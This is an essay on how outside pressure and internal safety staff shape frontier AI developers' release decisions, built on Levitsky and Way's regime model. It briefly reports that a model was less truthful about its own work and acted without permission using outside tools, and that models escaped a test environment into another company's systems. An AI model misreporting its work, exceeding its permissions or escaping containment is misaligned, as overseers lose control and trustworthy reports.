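# How external pressure and internal safety capacity jointly constrain frontier AI developers

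## What an AI company's safety staff can do and who can press it from outside

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Each company decides when a model is safe enough to release, within limits set by a few recent laws. Its safety staff test the model, build protections around it and advise the executives. Regulators, investors, customers, journalists and others outside the company push for more caution or for less. It is unclear how much either group changes what the companies do, and whether outside pressure works only where the safety staff are strong.

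In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after researchers raised safety problems. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. In internal tests, however, it was less truthful with users about what it had and had not done, and more prone to continue tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and stopping it from giving up too easily (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

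Two years earlier the same company had made the opposite choice. In spring 2024 executives had set a May launch date for GPT-4 Omni, and safety staff felt pressure to fit a new set of tests for catastrophic risk into one week, according to three people who spoke to the Washington Post. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* relays their account. The company invited employees to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the three, who asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation. The Sun Journal carried the Post article with that quote. The model was released in May.

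Researchers raised the alarm in 2026, but staff had also objected in 2024, so their objections alone may not explain the different outcome. Much had changed outside the company by then. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August a US senator, Lisa Blunt Rochester, demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their security (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra one day before AI executives were to meet President Trump (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The staff, the outsiders or both could have caused the delay.

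### From finished model to release

Most frontier developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. Companies began publishing these in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed by the end of 2025. Nine included conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. All twelve addressed accountability, though METR counted stated intentions as well as working arrangements.

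OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company decides whether to release a model. Staff test the model's capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and speeding up AI research. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. A model crosses the "High" threshold in biology, for instance, if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological threat. If a model has crossed a "High" threshold, staff describe the planned safeguards in a second report. The group can then recommend release, more testing, stronger safeguards, or narrower conditions of use. At a "Critical" threshold, staff must have safeguards in place even during development.

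The group's advice then goes to the chief executive, or to someone the chief executive names, who makes the decision. The chief executive may also decide without hearing the group, which cannot, in the drafters' word, "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. So nobody on the safety staff has a formal veto, but they can inform, recommend, and slow a decision by asking for more evidence.

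The faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra lay outside the framework's thresholds. The framework counts honesty and obedience to instructions as evidence that a model will not cause severe harm on its own, but it sets no release threshold for either. Jain's "bar" was presumably a standard that staff apply in addition to the published one. The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI promised in August 2026 to revise it.

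When OpenAI launches a model, it also publishes a system card, which reports the tests, risks and safeguards. The card is the company's own account of what it did, whereas the framework is a promise made in advance. Third-party evaluators check parts of that account. METR tests models for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research for scheming and deception, and Irregular for skill at cyberattack. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) observed in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that this checking rarely extends beyond the model itself. They saw little evidence that anyone checked whether a company followed its own framework, and they found that the risks of models used inside a company before release went largely unexamined. They propose an internal audit team that reports directly to the board, as listed companies commonly have.

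In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving evaluators permanent employee-level access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same commitment. But access does not give evaluators a veto, and *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that no laboratory has yet described who outside the company could stop anything.

### The four parts of safety capacity

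Safety capacity is what a company's safety staff can do. It has four parts: knowledge of the risks, resources, authority over decisions, and freedom to speak. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask what a person needs in order to halt a dangerous system, and their list is similar (information, authority, independence and time). Time, which they list separately, is often the scarcest resource. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days.

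A safety team can have expertise but lack time and authority. The people who tested GPT-4 Omni knew what to test for, but they had only a week and no say over the launch date. Those who complained to the press did so anonymously.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has real authority but may lack its own staff. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more data, and he recalled no pushback. But the committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group of lawyers and advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring, found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. OpenAI may have assigned people without announcing it. If the committee relies on the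 company's executives for information, however, it can act only on what they pass along.

Safety staff's freedom to speak depends partly on their contracts. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR reviewed, the company promises staff an anonymous channel for reporting breaches and says it will not bind current or former employees to non-disparagement terms that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

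### Why headcount misleads

Kolter told the court that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026). The figure covers people who build guardrails, test for catastrophic risks, train models to follow human values, or write the rules for how models should behave, along with several teams of investigators. It does not show which of them can delay a launch, and it can stay the same while the work changes. OpenAI has dissolved two teams that worked on the risks of more advanced AI, and Kolter responded that other teams now do some of that research.

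Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest better signs: whether anyone has used the power to stop a release or tested it under independent observation, how many decisions changed after somebody objected, and how long the checking took compared with the building. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a stake in the answers, but an outsider can ask these questions without buying anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn against relying on a count of stops, because frequent stops may mean either vigilant supervisors or sloppy work earlier on. They give more weight to the number of decisions that changed before a stop was necessary.

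OpenAI's committee has reported using its power to make two formal requests. OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee made them, so outsiders cannot judge whether they concerned serious or minor risks.

### Who can press from outside

External pressure is any attempt by people outside a company's leadership to change its conduct, in either direction. How hard each of them can push depends on how much the company needs them and how dense their everyday ties to it are. Political scientists call these two factors leverage and linkage.

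| Outsiders | What they can impose | What they can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators, legislators and courts | Fines, demands for documents, sworn testimony | Consent, where the law gives them a say |
| Investors | Conditions on their money, shareholder votes | New capital |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Prices and contract terms | The computing power that training needs |
| Large customers, including governments | Safety or access terms in a contract | Revenue, and entry to a public-sector market |
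| Third-party evaluators | Published criticism | Their endorsement |
| Press and public | Exposure, complaints to lawmakers | Custom and goodwill |
| Job candidates | Demands about the company's conduct | Their labour |

Outsiders have the most influence when a company legally needs their consent. When OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they let it proceed. One of them guarantees that the Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release. In that case outside pressure strengthened the committee's power, so external pressure and internal safety capacity are not always independent.

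Many outsiders push for speed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that developers train on, called warnings of human extinction "doomsday narratives", and Trump dismissed the danger to humanity as a "hoax", CBS News reported. Developers also have financial reasons to move quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that commits the company for years, and it must earn the money back.

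AI companies sometimes delay models despite pressure to move quickly. Eleven days after Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks to strengthen safety, and wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone could download, although downloadable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were attracting attention. Altman said the delay was for further safety testing, while the colleague in charge of the model spoke of wanting one the team could be proud of "along every axis", in Silicon UK's *OpenAI Delays Open Source Model Indefinitely*. Delays can therefore have commercial reasons as well as safety ones.

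### Three ways the forces could combine

Suppose that pressure for caution and safety capacity can each be weak or strong. Three simple accounts of how they combine make different predictions for the four possible situations.

| Pressure for caution | Safety capacity | Either suffices alone | Each needs the other | One crowds out the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | No change | No change | No change |
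| Strong | Weak | More caution | Little change beyond paperwork | More caution |
| Weak | Strong | More caution | Little change | More caution |
| Strong | Strong | More caution | More caution | No more caution than one force brings, perhaps less |

If either external pressure or internal safety capacity is enough on its own, a chief executive who fears outside pressure will slow down whatever the safety staff think, and a respected safety team will get its way even when outsiders aren't pressing the company. If each needs the other, outsiders who press a company with weak safety staff will get policies that nobody carries out, which organisational researchers call decoupling. Strong safety staff without outside backing will make their case and lose, because delay costs money and nobody penalises the company for rushing.

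Crowding out is less obvious. Staff may spend their days producing documents for regulators and have less time for the model, and executives may treat a legal minimum as enough. Not For Private Gain points to signs of this in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new framework, but only the older one includes a commitment to stop development at Critical capability until suitable safeguards exist. OpenAI in effect replies in the new framework's introduction, where it says the older one stays in use for practices that go beyond the law. The two texts cannot show whether crowding out has happened. Better evidence would be that staff lost a power they used to exercise, or stopped using it, after the law arrived.

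The table also shows why GPT-6.1 Astra proves little on its own. OpenAI was under heavy outside pressure and had researchers whose objections carried weight, which puts it in the bottom row, where the first two accounts agree. They disagree in the middle rows, so the useful cases are those with an alarmed public and a gutted safety team, or a strong safety team that nobody outside is watching.

### What comparing cases can establish

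Because nobody can assign safety teams to companies at random, the evidence comes from a small set of cases in which external pressure and internal safety capacity differed. Seven cases between 2023 and December 2026 are substantial enough to compare. They include a boardroom fight, a dispute with a defence ministry, new disclosure laws, and two developers with very wealthy owners.

Comparison of this kind is useful for refuting strong claims. One clear case of a company with weak safety staff changing its practice under pressure, and keeping the change, would refute the claim that outside pressure and internal safety capacity always need each other. The order of events also helps show what caused a change. If staff had asked for a safeguard for months and executives agreed to it the week a regulator called, the regulator and the staff who had the proposal ready probably both mattered.

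Seven episodes are too few to measure how much each force contributed, especially when the same few companies recur, hire each other's staff and react to the same scandals. Other causes changed over the same period. Between GPT-4 Omni and GPT-6.1 Astra, the models became far more dangerous, and Altman, who had the final say over releases, came to publicly favour a slowdown. The public record also overrepresents safety teams' defeats, because teams that lose tend to leak, while teams that quietly talk their managers out of a bad idea leave nothing for journalists to find. Political scientists who asked why Western pressure brought democracy to some authoritarian regimes and not others faced the same problem of entangled causes, but they had many more cases.

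## Authoritarian regimes under Western pressure after 1990

In the early 1990s, Western governments told many of the countries they aided that future money would depend on elections and human rights. Many rulers complied, at least on paper. Sub-Saharan Africa had 29 legal one-party states in 1989 and none by 1994. Events after the elections differed greatly from country to country, and the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way tried to explain why.

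Competitive authoritarian regimes hold real elections but tilt them heavily in favour of those in power. Opposition parties can campaign and occasionally win, but they face biased television, packed courts and a government that spends public money on its own campaign. Mexico's ruling party admitted that in 1994 it had outspent its two main rivals combined by thirteen to one.

*Competitive Authoritarianism* (Levitsky and Way, 2010) tracks all 35 countries that had competitive authoritarian regimes between 1990 and 1995, up to the end of 2008. Fifteen became democracies. In ten, which the book classes as stable, the ruler or a chosen successor stayed in power. In the other ten, the ruler fell, but the new government ruled in much the same way, using the courts and broadcasters it had inherited. The book attributes these differences to a country's vulnerability to Western pressure (leverage),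 the density of its ties to the West (linkage), and the strength of its ruling party and state (organisational power).

### Leverage and its three sources

Leverage is how much Western governments could hurt or help a regime, and how little the regime could do about it. A regime can be highly vulnerable to Western pressure even when no government is applying any.

Levitsky and Way trace leverage mainly to the size of a country's state and economy. Losing a loan quickly hurts a small, aid-dependent government, whereas Russia, with its nuclear weapons and oil, could withstand most of the pressure the West was prepared to apply. Leverage also falls when Western governments don't want to risk losing something else the country provides, such as oil or help with security. China and much of the Middle East largely escaped democratic pressure in the 1990s. Leverage is also lower when the regime has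 an outside backer whose money or protection lets it resist Western pressure, which political scientists call a black knight. Russia played this role for Belarus after 1994, and France did for Cameroon.

The African cases show what Western leverage can do largely on its own, because none of these countries had dense ties to the West. Levitsky and Way rate leverage as high in 12 of the 14 cases, all except Cameroon, which had French support, and Gabon, which had oil. Only three of the 12, Benin, Ghana and Mali, became democracies.

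### Why pressure alone bought elections and little more

Kenya is a typical case. In November 1991 its donors suspended new aid, and within weeks President Daniel arap Moi legalised opposition parties. Moi then won the elections of 1992 and 1997, while gangs with no formal link to the security forces attacked people from ethnic groups thought to favour the opposition. Levitsky and Way class Kenya as competitive authoritarian for the whole period to 2008.

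Donors asked chiefly for elections, partly because elections are easy to see. Fareed Zakaria, whom Levitsky and Way quote, asked how anyone could "televise the rule of law". A foreign observer can check whether a country held a vote and roughly whether officials counted it honestly, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether tax inspectors visit only the businesses that fund the opposition. Rulers learned to use methods like this, which could look like ordinary law enforcement from abroad. By 1997 Croatia's independent newspapers had faced more than 230 government-sponsored libel suits, and in Cameroon the authorities prosecuted over 50 journalists for libel in the late 1990s.

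Concessions made under pressure also tended to last only as long as the pressure did. Eduard Shevardnadze, then president of Georgia, predicted that after Westerners had fussed about electoral fraud for a few days, "life will go on as usual". In Cambodia, foreign governments pushed Hun Sen into legalising the opposition and holding competitive elections in the 1990s. As Western interest faded and Chinese support grew, he banned the main opposition party and jailed or exiled its leaders.

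Levitsky and Way (2005) argue in *International Linkage and Democratization* that diplomatic pressure and conditions on aid were rarely enough by themselves to bring democracy. Ties to the West contributed more consistently. Western governments never applied their conditions on aid consistently, however, and firmer use might have achieved more.

### What ties add

Linkage means the density of a country's everyday connections with the United States and the European Union. Levitsky and Way distinguish six kinds:

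- economic ties, through trade, investment and credit
- ties between governments, through alliances, treaties and international organisations
- technocratic ties, which arise when officials and advisers have studied in the West or worked for Western-led institutions
- social ties, through migration, tourism and relatives abroad
- information ties, through telephone, internet and Western media
- ties between civic groups, churches and parties and their Western partners

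Dense ties to the West make outsiders more likely to notice an abuse and act on it. When a government beats protesters in a country whose exiles vote in American elections and whose priests write to colleagues in Rome, the news reaches people who care. Proximity matters too. Way (2008), in *The Real Causes of the Color Revolutions*, points out that ethnic conflict in the Balkans threatened Western Europe with refugees, and that NATO went to war over Kosovo but did little about similar or worse crises elsewhere.

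Ties to the West also give people inside the country a personal stake in their government's good conduct. An exporter with American customers, or a minister who hopes for a post at the World Bank, has something to lose if the country becomes a pariah. Such people are often close to the ruler, who needs them.

Ties to the West also move money and prestige towards the opposition. Foreign foundations pay for offices and training where the government has cut off local funds. In Romania and Slovakia, opposition parties could truthfully tell voters that they were more likely than the government to get the country into the European Union. Voters in Ukraine or Georgia heard no such promise because the EU had not offered those countries membership.

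Together these effects produce what Levitsky and Way call a double boomerang, in which an abuse provokes reactions both abroad and at home, among people who fear losing their foreign ties. This happened in the Dominican Republic in 1994, when President Joaquín Balaguer was declared the winner of an election after his government had packed the electoral commission and manipulated the voter rolls on a large scale. Washington objected, and powerful Dominicans whose prosperity depended on the United States then turned against the government. Balaguer agreed to serve two years of the four-year term and not to stand again, and in 1996 the country held a fair election. The Kenyan government had also faced a foreign reaction in 1991, but much less opposition of this kind at home.

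### Organisational power

Whether a ruler can survive such a crisis depends on the people who carry out orders. Organisational power is the strength and cohesion of the ruling party and the state's coercive agencies. Strength is mainly reach, such as how many towns have a party branch and how many police the state can pay. Cohesion means that members obey even when it is dangerous or unprofitable, for instance when the ruler tells soldiers to fire on a crowd or asks local officials to falsify a vote count. Way adds that discretionary control of the economy can substitute for both. A president who decides who may sell oil can buy loyalty and deny opponents money.

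Parties that hold together only by handing out jobs and contracts often fall apart in a crisis, because members leave once the party looks likely to lose. Established ruling parties in Kenya, Malawi, Senegal and Zambia lost much of their leadership this way. Parties whose members had fought a war together fared better. Frelimo in Mozambique and ZANU-PF in Zimbabwe survived economic collapse without splitting.

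The size of the opposition mattered less than one might expect. In Armenia, between 100,000 and 200,000 people protested against a rigged presidential election in 1996, and the regime stayed. In Kyrgyzstan in 2005, President Askar Akayev fled during a rally of about 10,000. Foreign training did not guarantee success either. Before Belarus's 2006 election, Serbian, Slovak and Ukrainian activists advised an opposition that followed nearly all the lessons of earlier successes. It united behind one candidate, stayed non-violent, and pitched tents after the fraudulent vote. Way notes that President Alyaksandr Lukashenka never came close to falling. Many of the opposition leaders who won elsewhere, including those in Ukraine in 2004, had been in government shortly before and brought money and organisation with them.

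The weakness that brings down a ruler can also prevent democracy afterwards, because if the police, the courts and the parties are all weak, nobody can restrain the next president.

### The decision tree

Applying the model to a country starts with its ties to the West. If they are dense, the model predicts democracy, however strong the ruler's party. In Slovakia, for example, Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar abused the state media and harassed opponents in parliament, but he never tried to steal an election outright. Doing so would have kept Slovakia out of the EU, and voters knew it. He lost power after the 1998 election, and Slovakia became a democracy.

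If ties are weak but organisational power is high, the model predicts that the regime will survive. Armenia's rulers could withstand the protest of 1996 because their security forces had won a war with Azerbaijan two years earlier and obeyed the government's orders.

If a regime has weak ties to the West and little organisational power, the outcome depends on Western leverage. Where leverage is high, the ruler will probably fall, though democracy is unlikely to follow. In Georgia, the ruling party had largely disintegrated by 2002. The crowds that Shevardnadze faced in November 2003 were "undersized", according to Way's sources, but he no longer controlled the army or police, and he resigned. The next government harassed the main media companies and closed television stations during a state of emergency in 2007, and Levitsky and Way still classed Georgia as competitive authoritarian in 2008.

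Even a weak regime can survive where Western leverage is low. President Paul Biya of Cameroon held a contested election in 1992 and faced large protests in the years around it. Other donors were critical, but France continued to support him, and he was still in office in 2008.

Leverage is the last question, and it matters only for countries with weak ties to the West and weak rulers. In the model, foreign influence comes mostly from dense ties rather than from threats and rewards, and these ties also make threats more effective where Western governments use them.

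### How well the model fits

Levitsky and Way write that their three factors explain "a striking number of cases", and they name Benin, Ghana and Ukraine as countries that became democracies contrary to their theory. Their list of outcomes allows a rough check of their most important claim, which is about linkage, or ties to the West. They treat Eastern Europe and the Americas as high-linkage regions, and *The Dynamics of Competitive Authoritarianism in Low-Linkage Regions* (Levitsky and Way 2012) identifies Taiwan as the only high-linkage case in the rest of the sample.

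| Countries | Became democracies | Ruler fell, no democracy | Ruler or successor stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe, the Americas and Taiwan (13) | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Former Soviet Union, Africa and the rest of Asia (22) | 4 | 8 | 10 |

Predicting democracy for every country in the upper row and none in the lower would have been right for 29 of the 35 countries, compared with 20 for predicting that no country would democratise. The first prediction fails for Albania and Haiti, where rulers fell but democracy did not follow, and for Benin, Ghana, Mali and Ukraine, which democratised despite weak ties. All ten regimes that stayed in power were in the lower row.

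This is cruder than the model itself, since it only sorts countries by region and by whether they became democracies. In the book's appendices, Levitsky and Way score each country on each factor. They also try to predict whether an undemocratic regime will be stable, which is harder to check because organisational power is partly a matter of judgement. They admit that their scoring is subjective, but publish it so that others can dispute it. A regime that survived can look strong in hindsight. To reduce this bias, they use signs that existed beforehand, such as whether the ruling party came out of an armed struggle, but a sceptic could still dispute how much weight each sign deserves.

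The rule for counting a country as a democracy was also generous. A country qualified if it stayed democratic for three terms or was democratic at the end of 2008. Macedonia, counted as authoritarian until 2007, qualified under the second condition.

*Between Authoritarianism and Democracy*, a review of the book, praises its analysis of each factor but finds it less precise about how the three relate. In Serbia, for example, sanctions and NATO bombing, both forms of leverage, left Slobodan Milošević without money for patronage and salaries, and the heads of the army and secret police defected. But according to Way, the West intervened because Serbia was close to it and connected with it. Linkage could therefore explain the whole result or only why the intervention began, and the model gives no way to decide how much to attribute to linkage and how much to leverage.

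### Two rival accounts

Human rights scholars had already described how domestic complaints become foreign pressure. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued that citizens whose own government refuses to hear them send evidence to allies abroad, who persuade other governments or international bodies to press the offending state. The complaint then returns from outside like a boomerang. In the late 1970s, exiles and relatives of the disappeared supplied evidence that helped bring cuts in American aid to Argentina's military junta, which eventually let in foreign inspectors. In *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Sikkink extended the idea into a spiral of five phases. A government represses, denies that outsiders have any right to complain, makes tactical concessions such as releasing a few prisoners, formally accepts the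 norm by signing treaties and changing laws, and finally obeys it routinely. The third phase is the important one, because rulers who make small concessions start to argue in the language of rights, and activists at home, who now have a little more room, hold them to it. On this account, persuasion and shame matter along with material pressure, and small concessions can lead to larger ones. Levitsky and Way's evidence casts doubt on that progression, because many of the regimes they studied stayed in the third or fourth phase for fifteen years or more.

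In *The Europeanization of Central and Eastern Europe* (2005), Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier argue that governments trying to join the European Union adopt its rules when the reward is worth more to them than what they would lose at home by complying. Their external incentives model treats this as a bargain affected by four things: how clear the conditions are, how large and how near the reward is, whether the government believes both the promise and the threat to withhold it, and how many powerful people at home stand to lose. The last explains why offers of membership moved governments that were already close to democratic but did little with rulers for whom a fair election meant losing office. In Slovakia, the EU's warnings did not change Mečiar's behaviour much, and the offer of membership took full effect only after voters had replaced him.

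Levitsky and Way object that research on EU conditions looked almost entirely at countries with dense ties, so it could not separate the effect of the conditions from the effect of the ties. Their wider comparison adds countries that faced conditions without dense ties, where conditions achieved much less. However, none of those countries was offered anything as valuable as EU membership, so the smaller reward could also explain the difference. Their best evidence against a pure bargaining account is that Guyana, Mexico and the Dominican Republic became democracies with no EU accession on offer.

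### Do ties cause democracy, or follow from it?

Democracies trade with one another, join the same organisations and send one another students, so a country could have dense ties because it was already on the way to democracy. The model would then have cause and effect reversed. Two facts count against this as the main explanation. The EU gave Romania the prospect of membership in 1993, when observers considered Belarus, Russia and Ukraine more democratic, and Way attributes the choice to geography. Guyana, Macedonia and Romania also all democratised despite unfavourable domestic conditions, so it is hard to argue that they were already on the way to democracy and that this produced their ties.

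A third possibility, which is harder to exclude, is that other regional traits explain the apparent effect of linkage. Levitsky and Way themselves say that ties vary a great deal between regions and little within them. In a sample of 35 countries, it is therefore hard to separate linkage from anything else that countries in Eastern Europe or the Americas have in common, including democratic neighbours, earlier experience of elections, and higher incomes than most of Africa. Levitsky and Way try to address this by tracing events in each country to see whether businesspeople, officials and generals changed sides for fear of losing foreign connections. That is better evidence than the correlation, though a researcher who expects to find such a fear will usually find somebody who expressed it.

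Leaders can also change their country's ties to the West. Jakob Tolstrup, in *When Can External Actors Influence Democratization?* (2013), uses the term "gatekeeper elites" for the politicians, officials and business owners who decide how far to let outsiders in. Levitsky and Way treat ties mostly as a product of geography and history that a president can do little to change in a single term. A president can't change the distance from Brussels, but can expel foundations, send fewer students abroad, or sell the pipelines to a friendlier power. Belarus was less exposed to the West after 1994 partly because Lukashenka courted Moscow. Where gatekeepers have that much control, the weak ties that Levitsky and Way's model counts as a cause of the regime's survival are partly a result of the regime's own efforts to survive.

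### After Western dominance

Levitsky and Way originally expected ties to the West to favour democracy only while the West was dominant and wanted other countries to be democratic, and they did not think the same ties had done so during the Cold War. Ten years later, in *The New Competitive Authoritarianism*, Levitsky and Way (2020) reported that the favourable period had ended roughly fifteen years after the collapse of Soviet communism. China and Russia had by then become alternative backers for regimes across the world, whereas in the 1990s they had mattered mostly to their neighbours. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq and the 2008 financial crisis had cost Western governments prestige and confidence, and they put less effort into promoting democracy.

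Of the fifteen countries in the sample that counted as democracies in 2008, five were authoritarian again by 2019: Benin, Mali, Nicaragua, North Macedonia and Serbia. Three of them are in regions where ties to the West were supposed to protect democracy. Hungary, which had been democratic since 1990 and was never in the sample, also became competitive authoritarian. After 2010, Viktor Orbán's government packed the constitutional court, brought much of the private media under friendly control and redrew the electoral districts. The EU was divided and took little punitive action before 2018.

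Hungary's ties with the rest of Europe were as dense as ever, so ties alone are not enough to restrain a government. Levitsky and Way explain that ties matter when local politicians and business leaders expect bad behaviour to put them at risk. If they expect no penalty, they have no reason to confront the government. The external incentives model explains Hungary more simply. Hungary joined the EU in 2004, and a reward already received is not much of an incentive. But the same thing happened in Honduras, which had no comparable reward to collect.

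The United States condemned the Honduran coup of 2009 and suspended part of its aid, but much of the country's elite went along with it, encouraged by Republicans in Washington. President Juan Orlando Hernández later won a second term, despite a constitutional ban, in a vote marred by irregularities, and the Trump administration stayed silent. In Nicaragua, President Daniel Ortega received an estimated $4.5 billion in Venezuelan aid and was useful to Washington on drugs and border security. Trade and American assistance held steady until 2017, even though Ortega had by then stripped the main opposition of its seats in the legislature.

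Few competitive authoritarian regimes became full dictatorships. Levitsky and Way counted 32 competitive authoritarian regimes in 2019, compared with 35 in the early 1990s, and only five of the original 35 had closed off competition altogether. They attribute this partly to the continuing appeal of elections and partly to weak organisation. Two-thirds of the 32 were in Africa, where many governments lack the police, money or disciplined party needed to shut down the opposition. In Kyrgyzstan in 2010, a few thousand lightly armed protesters overwhelmed the police and took over government buildings in the capital.

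The Honduran business leaders and officers who stood by Hernández had similar ties to the United States as the Dominicans who abandoned Balaguer in 1994, but only the Dominicans had good reason to think that Washington would punish them for a stolen election.

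## What the regime model predicts for an AI company

Much of Levitsky and Way's model of presidents and ruling parties also applies to AI companies. Executives, like presidents, face outsiders who want them to change and can hurt them if they refuse. Whether executives give in may depend on how much they need those outsiders, how many people inside the company have outside ties, and how firmly the executives control the company.

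Nobody appears to have published this translation before, though several writers have compared technology companies with states. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) reviews some of that work, including Vili Lehdonvirta's argument that the big platforms rule the internet like autocrats. Its own framework covers how states and AI companies strengthen or weaken each other, and has little to do with disagreements inside a company. Every's *The King Is Back in the Castle* (2023) compared OpenAI's firing of Sam Altman, and his reinstatement five days later, with Venezuela's short-lived coup of 2002.

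The closest comparison is *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), in which a political economist who studies constitutions likens Anthropic to Prussia under Frederick the Great, a tolerant king whose successors were free to abandon his values. Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the "constitution" that guides its model Claude, and can rewrite it at will. Unlike Levitsky and Way's model, the essay is about which rules should bind a company, not which pressures influence it.

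AI safety advocates have also looked to animal-welfare campaigns, in which some activists advise companies and others embarrass them. According to *Corporate campaigns work*, almost everyone who studies these campaigns closely finds them very cost-effective, at least in the short term. But it is easier to check whether a farm has removed its cages than whether a company has tested a model properly.

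### Translating the terms

| In the study of regimes | In an AI company |
|---|---|
| Leverage: a small or aid-dependent economy | Dependence on capital, chips, contracts and legal permission |
| Linkage: trade, migration, foreign study, media | Shared staff, evaluator access, publication, customer ties |
| Organisational power: a cohesive party and police | Leadership control |
| Insiders who fear losing their foreign ties | Safety staff, and others with a reputation outside |
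| Alternative backer: Russia for Belarus | A rich owner, a parent company or a friendly government |
| Outcome: lasting democracy | Caution that outlasts the pressure |

A company can depend less on one outsider while depending more on another. Anthropic was in this position when it filed its prospectus before selling shares in 2026. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had about $131 billion in hand, so it could manage for a while without new investors. But its computing commitments of roughly $800 billion make it depend more on its customers. Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for that computing, and it warned that major cloud providers also compete with it, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

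Customers can supply both leverage and linkage. A bank has leverage because it could take its revenue elsewhere. It has linkage if its engineers talk every week to the people who build the model, and those engineers may hear about a fault long before the bank's directors do.

Company leaders are gatekeepers too, and they can cut these ties more easily than a president can. Within weeks, an executive can end an evaluator's access, stop publishing research or add a confidentiality clause.

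### Where safety staff belong in the model

Safety staff are easily misclassified as organisational power. In the regime model, a strong internal organisation helps rulers resist foreign pressure, so counting safety staff as part of it would lead the model to predict that companies with stronger safety teams are better at defying outsiders.

Safety staff are more like the Dominican businesspeople who turned against President Balaguer to protect their American ties. A safety researcher may hope to work at a university or government institute, and has colleagues elsewhere who would hear about a botched test, so safety staff have their own reasons to want the company to behave well. Their influence depends on whether the executives need them, as Balaguer needed his business supporters.

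The counterpart of organisational power is leadership control, the ability of a company's leaders to keep staff and owners united and resist demands. A company can have both strong leadership control and strong safety staff. Anthropic, for example, employs many safety researchers, and according to thezvi, its founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues.

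Safety staff can nevertheless help leaders resist outside pressure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model early to meet a launch date. Executives can then show critics such an approval. A team with expertise and a large budget but no freedom to speak may therefore make a company harder for outsiders to pressure.

### When a company skips a safety step

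Suppose that a safety step, such as two more weeks of testing, costs a company an amount c. Let L be the loss that outsiders can impose on the company for skipping the step, and p the chance that they find out and act. A company that cares only about money skips the step when

c > p × L

L is leverage, measured in dollars. Dense ties and outspoken staff raise p. In this example, the step costs $40 million. The example's figures are invented, and real executives would have only a rough idea of theirs.

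| p | L | Expected loss from skipping | If executives decide | If safety staff hold a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500 million | $25 million | Skip | Take the step |
| 15% | $500 million | $75 million | Take the step | Take the step |
| 15% | $100 million | $15 million | Skip | Take the step |

At first, outsiders could do a great deal of damage but probably won't hear about the missing tests, so the company skips them. Then safety staff become freer to talk to an evaluator, which raises the chance that outsiders find out, p, to 15% and makes skipping the tests cost more than running them. Later the company finds new investors and customers, which cuts the damage outsiders could do, L, to $100 million. It skips the tests again, although its staff are as outspoken as before.

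Because the inequality multiplies p by L, raising either one has more effect when the other is large. Raising p by ten percentage points adds $50 million to the expected loss when L is $500 million, but only $10 million when L is $100 million. This partly supports the idea that outside pressure and safety staff are effective only together. But a large enough threat can make up for weak staff, since the company will take the step once L exceeds $800 million even if p stays at 5%.

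Safety staff can also change the decision without outside help. If they persuade the executives that the step is worth $20 million to the company for its own sake, that value plus the $25 million expected loss from skipping it exceeds the step's cost. They could also find a way to run the tests for $20 million, which is less than the expected loss. Staff therefore have an everyday influence on decisions beyond their role as informants.

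If safety staff have a veto, whether the company takes the step no longer depends on p and L. The company takes it in all three rows because the executives no longer make the comparison, provided that the staff want the step and don't give in to pressure to approve early.

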